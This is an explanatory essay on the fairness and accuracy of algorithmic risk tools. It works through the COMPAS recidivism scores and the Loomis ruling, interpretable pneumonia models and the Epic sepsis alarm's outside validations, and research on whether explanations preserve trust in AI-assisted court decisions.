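In Group A the tool correctly flags 30 of the 50 reoffenders. If those 30 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, it flagged 50 people, 20 of them wrongly. That is 40 per cent of the 50 people who did not reoffend. In Group B it correctly flags 18 of the 30 reoffenders. Those 18 are 60 per cent of the 30 people flagged, so 12 were flagged wrongly. That is only 17 per cent of the 70 people who did not reoffend.

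Chouldechova gives the general relationship, which in words is:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. The tool correctly flags p × s of the group. There are (1 − v) ÷ v wrong flags for each correct one, and dividing the wrongly flagged share of the group by 1 − p gives the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. If v and s are the same in both groups, only p ÷ (1 − p) can differ. It is 1 in Group A and 0.43 in Group B.

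In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. If v and s had equalled their overall values in both groups, the formula would give wrongful-flag rates of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. The difference in rearrest rates alone would thus produce about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found. The rest arises mainly because the program flagged 72 per cent of the Black defendants who were rearrested but only 52 per cent of the white defendants who were.

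Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a flag. Their three conditions were that scores are calibrated in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. The two groups of 100 show why these conflict. If scores are calibrated, each group's scores add up to the number of people in it who reoffend, so Group A's total is 50. If its 50 reoffenders average 0.6, their scores add up to 30, which leaves 20 for the 50 non-reoffenders, an average of 0.4. Group B's total is 30. If its 30 reoffenders also average 0.6, their scores add up to 18, which leaves 12 for the 70 non-reoffenders, an average of 0.17.

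The conflict disappears if both groups reoffend at the same rate, because the same arithmetic then applies to each. It also disappears if prediction is perfect, because reoffenders then all score 1 and everyone else scores 0. A tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the data come close to one of these cases. For tools that flag people, there is also no conflict if the flags are never wrong, because the wrongful-flag rate is then zero in both groups, even if the tool misses some reoffenders. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that these results apply equally to human decision-makers who estimate risk.

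### What each choice costs

A designer can still decide which condition to give up. The table compares the tool described above with one whose errors are equally common in both groups.

| | Equally informative flags: A | Equally informative flags: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
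| Others flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 32 (56%) |

When error rates are equal, flagged people in one group have a 75 per cent chance of reoffending, compared with 56 per cent in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this gives a decision-maker an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group, which many people want a fair tool to prevent.

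Another option is to keep flags equally informative for both groups and reduce wrongful flags by missing more reoffenders. Chouldechova calculated that to bring the wrongful-flag rate for Black defendants in Broward County down to the rate for white defendants, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let a flag mean different things for different groups, for example by setting a different cut-off for each. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation.

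The same program could be unfair in one office and harmless in another, depending on what happens to people with high scores. If people with high scores get a 12-month sentence and others get none, error rates of 45 and 23 per cent mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve, on average, about two and a half months more than white defendants who would not have. But if a high score leads to drug treatment or help with finding work, someone wrongly given one may benefit from it.

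The data also record arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes, so some people counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the difference between 51 and 39 per cent partly reflects policing. Both sides' figures would then be unreliable, and a tool that passed every fairness test on arrest data could still fail those tests if they were run on the crimes people actually committed.

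### A sentence informed by a secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when refusing probation. Loomis was sentenced to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

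Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that nobody could check a score's accuracy without knowing how the program weighed its factors. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. European law gives people a right to reasons for some automated decisions, but Loomis had to rely on the constitutional guarantee of due process.

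The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could check the 21 answers listed in it, including that he had 12 previous arrests, and could bring other evidence that the score was wrong. If he had actually had 11 arrests, Loomis could have corrected the number, but he could not have known whether the correction should change his score.

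The court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities. The warning must also state that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

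These conditions reduce the harm a bad score can do, but they don't let a judge tell whether a particular score is bad. They are also hard to apply. The trial judge said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court relied on this. But a score that never changes a decision is useless, and if it does change one, it has presumably determined the outcome. The court had less extreme uses in mind, such as setting the terms of supervision. It also allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that scores may not determine who goes there.

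Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". At the hearing the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it.

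Secrecy also affected the argument about sex discrimination, because neither side could prove how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court decided that using gender was acceptable either way because it made the scores more accurate. Data from Broward County, which used a general version of the test, give some support for this: 61 per cent of men rated high risk reoffended, against 48 per cent of women. In effect the court preferred a score that means the same for both sexes, although it did not present this as a choice between measures of fairness.

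The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, objects that the Wisconsin court, by upholding the trade-secret claim, made it harder for defendants to find out what population the tool's developers had used as a comparison. He argues that courts should apply the ordinary rules on expert evidence, which require the data behind a prediction to fit the person in question. The Wisconsin court had noted that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Slobogin criticizes this exemption because it means American law examines expert evidence more strictly in a lawsuit over money than in a hearing that can send someone to prison.

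### Untrained people and a two-variable rule

The secrecy of COMPAS might have been acceptable if the tool had been far more accurate than any alternative. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared its accuracy with that of people, using the Broward County data. They recruited 400 participants online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice, and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. On average they were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS.

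Dressel and Farid also built simple statistical models. One that used only age and number of previous convictions was 67 per cent accurate, according to GCN (2018). GCN also reported that a team led by Cynthia Rudin at Duke University had matched COMPAS with a few rules about age, sex and convictions. Farid explained that young people with many convictions are high-risk, which he called "kind of obvious". In the Loomis case, Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study with a similar finding, that predictions based on four simple facts did as well as COMPAS.

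Equivant replied that the study misrepresented the program and questioned how the researchers had tested it. In an email reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Dressel and Farid answered that however many factors COMPAS used, a two-factor model was just as accurate.

Lin, Jung and colleagues gave a more substantial reply in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with people 64 per cent accurate and COMPAS 65 per cent. They then gave some participants no feedback, because judges rarely learn soon, if ever, whether their predictions were right. About half the defendants reoffended, and feedback made little difference to how well people predicted this. But only 11 per cent had a new arrest for violence, which people predicted with 60 per cent accuracy without feedback and 83 per cent with it, compared with 89 per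 cent for COMPAS. The COMPAS figure is less impressive than it looks, because someone who predicted that nobody would be violent would also have scored about 89 per cent.

Their other test avoids this difficulty by measuring how well people and tools rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues gave participants ten more facts about each defendant, such as details of employment and drug use, to imitate the fuller files that judges see. In one set of cases, the half that participants considered riskiest contained 58 per cent of the reoffenders, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure was 74 per cent for the LSI-R, a widely used tool, and 80 per cent for a statistical model that the researchers built.

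Farid replied, in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that judges and parole boards gain knowledge over the years, so participants who get no feedback are a poor substitute for them. Dressel added that 65 to 70 per cent accuracy is too low for decisions about people's liberty. Lin and colleagues make a good case that statistical tools can beat unaided judgement when the decision involves a lot of information. But their results give no reason to keep a formula secret, since they used a model of a published type and it did at least as well as the commercial tools.

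### What openness would have changed

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the two-variable model had nearly the same accuracy and racial bias as COMPAS. A defendant could work through such a rule on paper, find any mistake in their age or record, and see how correcting it would change the result. This would have addressed much of Loomis's complaint but not ProPublica's, because among people who did not reoffend, the chance of being flagged would still have differed by race.

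ProPublica, by contrast, found the unequal error rates without seeing the formula, using scores and later outcomes it obtained through Florida's open-records law. Transparency about a tool's formula helps a defendant contest a score, while transparency about its results helps the public judge whether courts should use the tool at all. Loomis did not have access to the formula, and in 2016 Wisconsin had not yet produced information about the tool's results there.

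Neither kind of openness settles which measure of fairness should count. Someone using the NIST formula could give COMPAS a high mark because 63 and 59 per cent are close, or a low one because 45 and 23 per cent are far apart. Averaging the two marks would only hide the choice. Openness lets defendants, judges and victims of crime see which measure an official has chosen and object to it. They may still disagree, because each group suffers from different mistakes.

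### Risk scores since then

*Algorithmic fairness*, an article from August 2025, reports that judges and parole boards have come to depend more on risk scores over the past decade, and that COMPAS remains one of the best-known tools and the most criticised. It describes defendants with high scores losing the chance of a lighter sentence or early release. If that is common, courts are using scores in much the way that the Wisconsin court tried to prevent.

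Slobogin, writing in May 2026, supports using risk tools but wants an independent body, such as a university or government institute, to help examine each one before any court relies on it. Most defendants in these cases are poor, and their lawyers cannot afford to investigate a formula. When each side calls one expert, a judge may also think an eccentric view is as respectable as the consensus. Slobogin also wants regular audits, because a tool can become inaccurate as policing, crime rates and the population change. His four tests of a tool's accuracy are whether it separates high-risk from low-risk people, gives correct probabilities, is up to date and produces consistent results when different assessors use it. None of these tests compares error rates between racial groups, so a tool could pass them all and still have the gap that ProPublica found.

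## Two hospital models that looked accurate

One of Slobogin's tests for a risk tool is whether it separates high-risk from low-risk people. Two kinds of hospital model, one for pneumonia and one for sepsis, did this well on their developers' data. But the pneumonia kind would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home, and the sepsis kind missed two-thirds of the cases it was supposed to catch. Researchers found the pneumonia flaw by reading a model's rules, and the sepsis flaw by testing the model on another hospital's patients, without needing to know how it worked.

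Discrimination is a model's ability to separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and statisticians usually measure it with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that a perfect model has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, a model can have a high AUC and still overestimate everyone's risk.

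### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and often safer. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each factor a fixed weight. A third method produced if-then rules that people could read. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

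The rule was true of the data, but using it to choose treatment would have been dangerous. In an invented example, 20 per cent of asthma patients would die of pneumonia if treated at home, compared with 10 per cent of other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they send these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment cuts their death rate to 5 per cent. The hospital's records now show a death rate of 5 per cent with asthma and 10 per cent without. A program with data on asthma but not on intensive care will attribute the difference to asthma. This is confounding, in which a factor missing from the analysis distorts the link between two others. If the hospital then used the program to decide whom to send home, it would send home the asthma patients, and 20 per cent of them would die.

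The problem didn't show up in the accuracy score because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care. In the invented example, the model predicts that 5 per cent of asthma patients will die, and in the test data 5 per cent do. A corrected model that predicted 20 per cent would appear to overestimate the risk fourfold, and its AUC would probably be lower. The original model accurately predicted the risk of death under the usual care, but doctors needed to know the risk without that care.

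The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they gave up on the networks because they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it from negative to positive.

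### One curve for each factor

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each factor. The curve for age shows how many points each age adds to a patient's risk or takes away from it, and other curves do the same for temperature, blood pressure and so on:

risk score = baseline + points for age + points for asthma + points for temperature + …

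The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. Being 86 adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14 per cent if everything else about the patient is neutral. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another point, which raises the risk to about 30 per cent or more. Caruana and colleagues also included some pairs of factors, such as age with cancer, shown as coloured maps. Their pneumonia model had 46 single factors and 10 pairs.

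They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also used a much larger dataset to build a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Method | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
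| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate method tested on pneumonia and nearly matched the best opaque method on readmission. The comparison leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, but Caruana and colleagues put those networks' advantage over logistic regression on the pneumonia data at about 0.02 in AUC. That would give the networks an AUC of roughly 0.86, about the same as the readable model's.

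The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its users could delete that term or redraw it to show a higher risk, but they would partly be guessing how much higher, since the records presumably contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which no one on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also did better because they got earlier and more aggressive treatment.

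Other curves were harder to interpret. Risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because retirees had different insurance or habits, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat the very old differently or perhaps by accident. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and would change if someone added or removed a factor. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), if the model had a factor for the care that patients received, it would probably show asthma raising the risk. But a hospital deciding whether to admit someone would then have to use the model to predict that person's risk without that care.

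Even so, the asthma case is probably the best practical argument for reading a model's reasons. A doctor could recognise the error at a glance, and testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have made the error look correct.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, whose team matched COMPAS with a few simple rules, argued from cases like these that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, 2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret, so even a short formula can be one.

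Her first reason is that opaque models are often no more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful factors, such as age or number of convictions, simple and complex methods tend to perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team could read the results, which helped them find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

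She also argues that an added explanation has to be wrong some of the time. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. Someone who approximated it with a rule about race might predict most of its outputs correctly and wrongly conclude that the model used race.

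Readable models also make it easier to add information that the data leave out. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A readable score would show them that it was missing. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, concludes that black boxes should not be used for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and that it is unclear whether they are ever necessary.

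One objection is that opaque models are sometimes much better. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, though additive models remain competitive on data arranged in tables. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition, where it is harder to define a readable model. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but says she has never come across one. Even on tabular data, the neural network presented in *XNNTab* (2025) beat the standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. Its designers also built it to be interpretable, however, so the result is stronger evidence against the older readable models than against Rudin's view.

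In medicine, recent evidence mostly supports her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models identified people who had been told they had had a heart attack, using 442,067 answers to an American health survey. A readable additive model had an AUC of 0.843, and the best of the ten had 0.844. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of many studies, found that random forests and boosted trees had no substantial advantage over logistic regression.

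A harder objection for Rudin is that models described as readable may not be readable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps in current additive models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know, and proposes restricting them to simple shapes. Size is also a problem. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to go through them all. Instead, they presented three patients, with the six most important terms for each. This shows a doctor can follow individual predictions, but an error like the one about asthma could easily be among the thousands of terms nobody looked at.

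A model can also sometimes be repaired without examining how it works. With the same cut-off for both sexes, the additive model in the heart survey detected 75 per cent of women's heart attacks and 89 per cent of men's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed the gap by editing the model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. Setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked just as well, even on an opaque model. Both repairs brought the detection rates closer together but widened the difference between the sexes in how informative a positive result was, the same conflict Chouldechova described for COMPAS.

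Rudin's argument is about experts examining a whole model before anyone depends on it. Showing a doctor an explanation for each patient is a different practice, with different evidence for and against it.

### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, released a program that repeatedly calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had built and validated the program on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

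In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of the program on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUC was 0.63. The table shows the results at the alert level the team examined, a score of 6 or more.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

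The program missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays. Only 12 per cent of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught. It identified 183 whom they had not treated in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the gap between the two AUCs. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the program learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Although Singh said that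 Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", since the two sides had defined sepsis differently, a warning is useful only if it arrives before the doctor has noticed the sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings, telling Tech Brew (2021) that the test had skipped the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the program. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic also said the Michigan team had set the alert level too low, and that a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina had linked the program to a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis deaths. Epic was right that a higher alert level would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the alert level. The South Carolina result is more relevant to patients than any AUC, though a link does not show that the program caused the reduction.

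*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), on a second University of Michigan study, of 77,000 patients, reports an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the program was picking up signs in the records that doctors were already worried. Doctors' decisions had thus distorted both sets of records, because their treatment changed which pneumonia patients died and showed which patients they already suspected of having sepsis.

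The researchers discovered this without an explanation of any prediction, though reading the model might have helped. It used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who saw that could have asked whether the alert would come too late. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the model as a form of logistic regression with the same fixed weights everywhere. Logistic regression is one of the simpler kinds of model, but this one was a black box by Rudin's definition because it was proprietary.

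The program was also not robust. In a study of nine hospitals, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the study's researchers. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the program did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

### The second version

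Epic started work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported that the company had adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and are harder to interpret. Hospitals can now tune the model on their own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

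*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the tuned version on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The tuned version beat the old one at all four, and it still did fairly well on predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This doesn't show that opaque models are better, because Epic had changed the definition and the tuning along with the type of model.

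False alarms remain common. With the alert level set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

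Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without tuning on 31,951 stays at hospitals around Boston. When they used only each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged every prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method is the usual one, but it makes the model look better for two reasons. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm, and the method doesn't count false alarms that patients with sepsis set off long before they became ill.

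| Test | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Nine hospitals | 1 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2, tuned | 0.82–0.92 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, highest score per patient | 2, untuned | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, every prediction | 2, untuned | 0.62 |

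### Reading a model or testing it elsewhere

Testing the pneumonia models at a second hospital would probably not have exposed the asthma error. Doctors there would also have sent asthma patients to intensive care, so the AUC would have stayed high. The error would have become apparent only once a hospital acted on the predictions. The original project was planning a clinical trial, and if nobody had read the rules, the deaths of asthma patients in that trial could have been the first sign of the error.

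Reading a model reveals an error only when the reader knows something that contradicts the model. Doctors could recognize the asthma error because they all know that asthma is dangerous, but nobody knew whether the jump in risk at age 67 was real. Reading the sepsis program would also have revealed little about how its performance varied, because its weights were the same in all nine hospitals while the patients differed. The Michigan team did not have to guess in advance what might be wrong, because measuring the AUC and counting false alarms would have exposed almost any serious weakness.

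Outside tests can have a problem similar to the asthma one. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If both the doctors and the program missed a case, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis and the program as correct. Tests are also less independent once a hospital has switched the alerts on, because an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence that it was right. These AUCs also don't measure whether fewer patients died.

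Reading a model requires medical knowledge and access to the model, which its owner can refuse. A hospital can test a model without the owner's help if it has enough patients, good records and staff who can analyse them. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to record a new model's scores at first without showing them to doctors. Many hospitals skip such checks, according to Wong and colleagues, and small ones may struggle to do them. Hospitals also don't always act on what others find. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the sepsis program.

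## Explaining court rulings that go against people

Courts seldom find out later whether a ruling was right, whereas a hospital can usually check a sepsis alarm against whether the patient becomes seriously ill. When a landlord and a tenant disagree about who should pay for a damaged floor, nothing that happens later will show who was right, and the loser will probably think the court got it wrong. AI may soon decide such cases. IBTimes UK's *The AI Judge Is Coming* (2026) reported that Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, expects machines to resolve some small disputes. Almost every such case will have a loser, and the courts will want that person to keep trusting them even though a machine made the decision.

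### The argument from disagreement

The usual argument for giving reasons to the losing side is that trust in a court has to survive disagreement. If people could trust only the decisions they liked, a court would lose the trust of one side in every case, and the winner's trust would last only until the winner lost. But a loser who is told only the result cannot tell whether the judge weighed the evidence differently from them, overlooked part of it or was prejudiced. Reasons let them tell, and if the reasons show an honest difference of judgement, the loser can think the ruling wrong and still trust the court.

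Suppose a court orders a tenant to pay £900 for a damaged floor and explains why. It might say that the landlord's dated photographs outweighed her account. She may think the photographs prove less than the court supposed, but she can see how a fair judge could disagree with her. The court might instead say that she never sent in an inventory from the day she moved in. If she did send one, she has found a mistake. Or it might say that tenants of her age tend to be careless, which would show her that the court was prejudiced.

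Only the reasons about the photographs should leave her trust intact. If the argument is right, explanations will maintain trust when a ruling was reasonable and lower it when it was not. Jacovi and colleagues set a similar condition for warranted trust, which must be able to fall if the system gets worse. An experiment that finds only that explanations raise trust tests at most half of this prediction.

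Trust probably does not always require reasons. In England and the United States, juries convict people of serious crimes without giving any, and many people accept the verdicts. This may be because jury trials are public. A defendant who has heard every witness and the judge's directions can guess why the jury convicted, whereas a tenant whose papers went into a program has no basis for a guess. This suggests a weaker claim, that people need reasons when they cannot see the process for themselves. That claim is easier to defend and covers most uses of AI in court.

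### Research on how people take losing

The argument draws on research into procedural justice, which is the perceived fairness of how a decision was reached, apart from the result. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied it in the 1970s by comparing ways of running a trial. They thought people wanted a say in the process because they expected it to get them a fairer result. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also take how an authority treats them as a sign of whether it regards them as full members of the group, and that they care about this even when it doesn't affect the result.

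Lind and two other psychologists, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could give their views before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their views could no longer change the target, still rated the procedure fairer than those who had no chance to speak.

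People who think a procedure was fair tend to think better of its result, even when the result is bad for them. This is known as the fair process effect (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Decision Making*). It matters to courts in practice, since there is evidence that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*).

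This research is good evidence that people can still trust a court after it rules against them. It is weaker evidence that giving reasons maintains that trust, because reasons are only one part of fair treatment, along with a hearing, consistent rules and ordinary politeness. The experiment with the students even poses a small problem for the argument from disagreement. The students felt better treated because they had a chance to speak, although it was useless to them. An explanation might likewise make a litigant feel better treated without helping them judge the ruling.

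### The Dublin study

The most direct test so far comes from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. Researchers there asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group was told how the AI worked, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

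When people received an explanation, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

These are large changes for a few lines of text, but the press release's title makes them sound larger. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint, explanations moved people from fairly clear distrust to roughly neutral on reliability, and left emotional trust below the midpoint. The average participant still leaned towards appealing.

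The two explanations had similar effects, which is harder to reconcile with the argument from disagreement. Only an account of how the AI reached its recommendation in this case could help the loser spot a mistake in it. A general description of the system would be the same even if the court had lost the tenant's inventory. Yet the general description reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the specific account. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from something other than being able to check the ruling.

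The researchers' analysis suggests that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected. Respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanations and trust, more than any other aspect of perceived fairness they measured. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that explanations "signal that the court respects people's need to understand". This is close to what Lind and Tyler would have predicted. The percentages deserve some caution, though, because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not feelings of respect, and people who trust a court for some other reason may also be more inclined to say that it respects them.

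Participants in the study imagined losing, but they may not have thought the court was wrong. Real litigants usually arrive with a view of the facts, and often with months of anger at the other side. A person with no such view has little basis for disputing the court's explanation.

### Where explanations helped and where they did nothing

René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) came closer to studying real disappointment. It looked at about a hundred students on an online course who marked one another's work, with an algorithm that adjusted the marks for harsh or careless markers. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless the grade came with a short explanation of the adjustment. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally with or without an explanation. This fits the argument well, because reasons mattered only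 when people disagreed with the result.

But students in another group also saw the raw marks their classmates had given and more detail about the adjustment, and this erased the gain in trust among disappointed students. A common interpretation is that too much information overwhelms people. Another is that the extra detail gave students something to object to, such as a raw mark higher than the final one. If so, they lost trust because they could see what had happened to their grade. The experiment did not separate students who had overrated their own work from those whose classmates had marked it inaccurately, so we cannot tell whether the loss of trust was justified.

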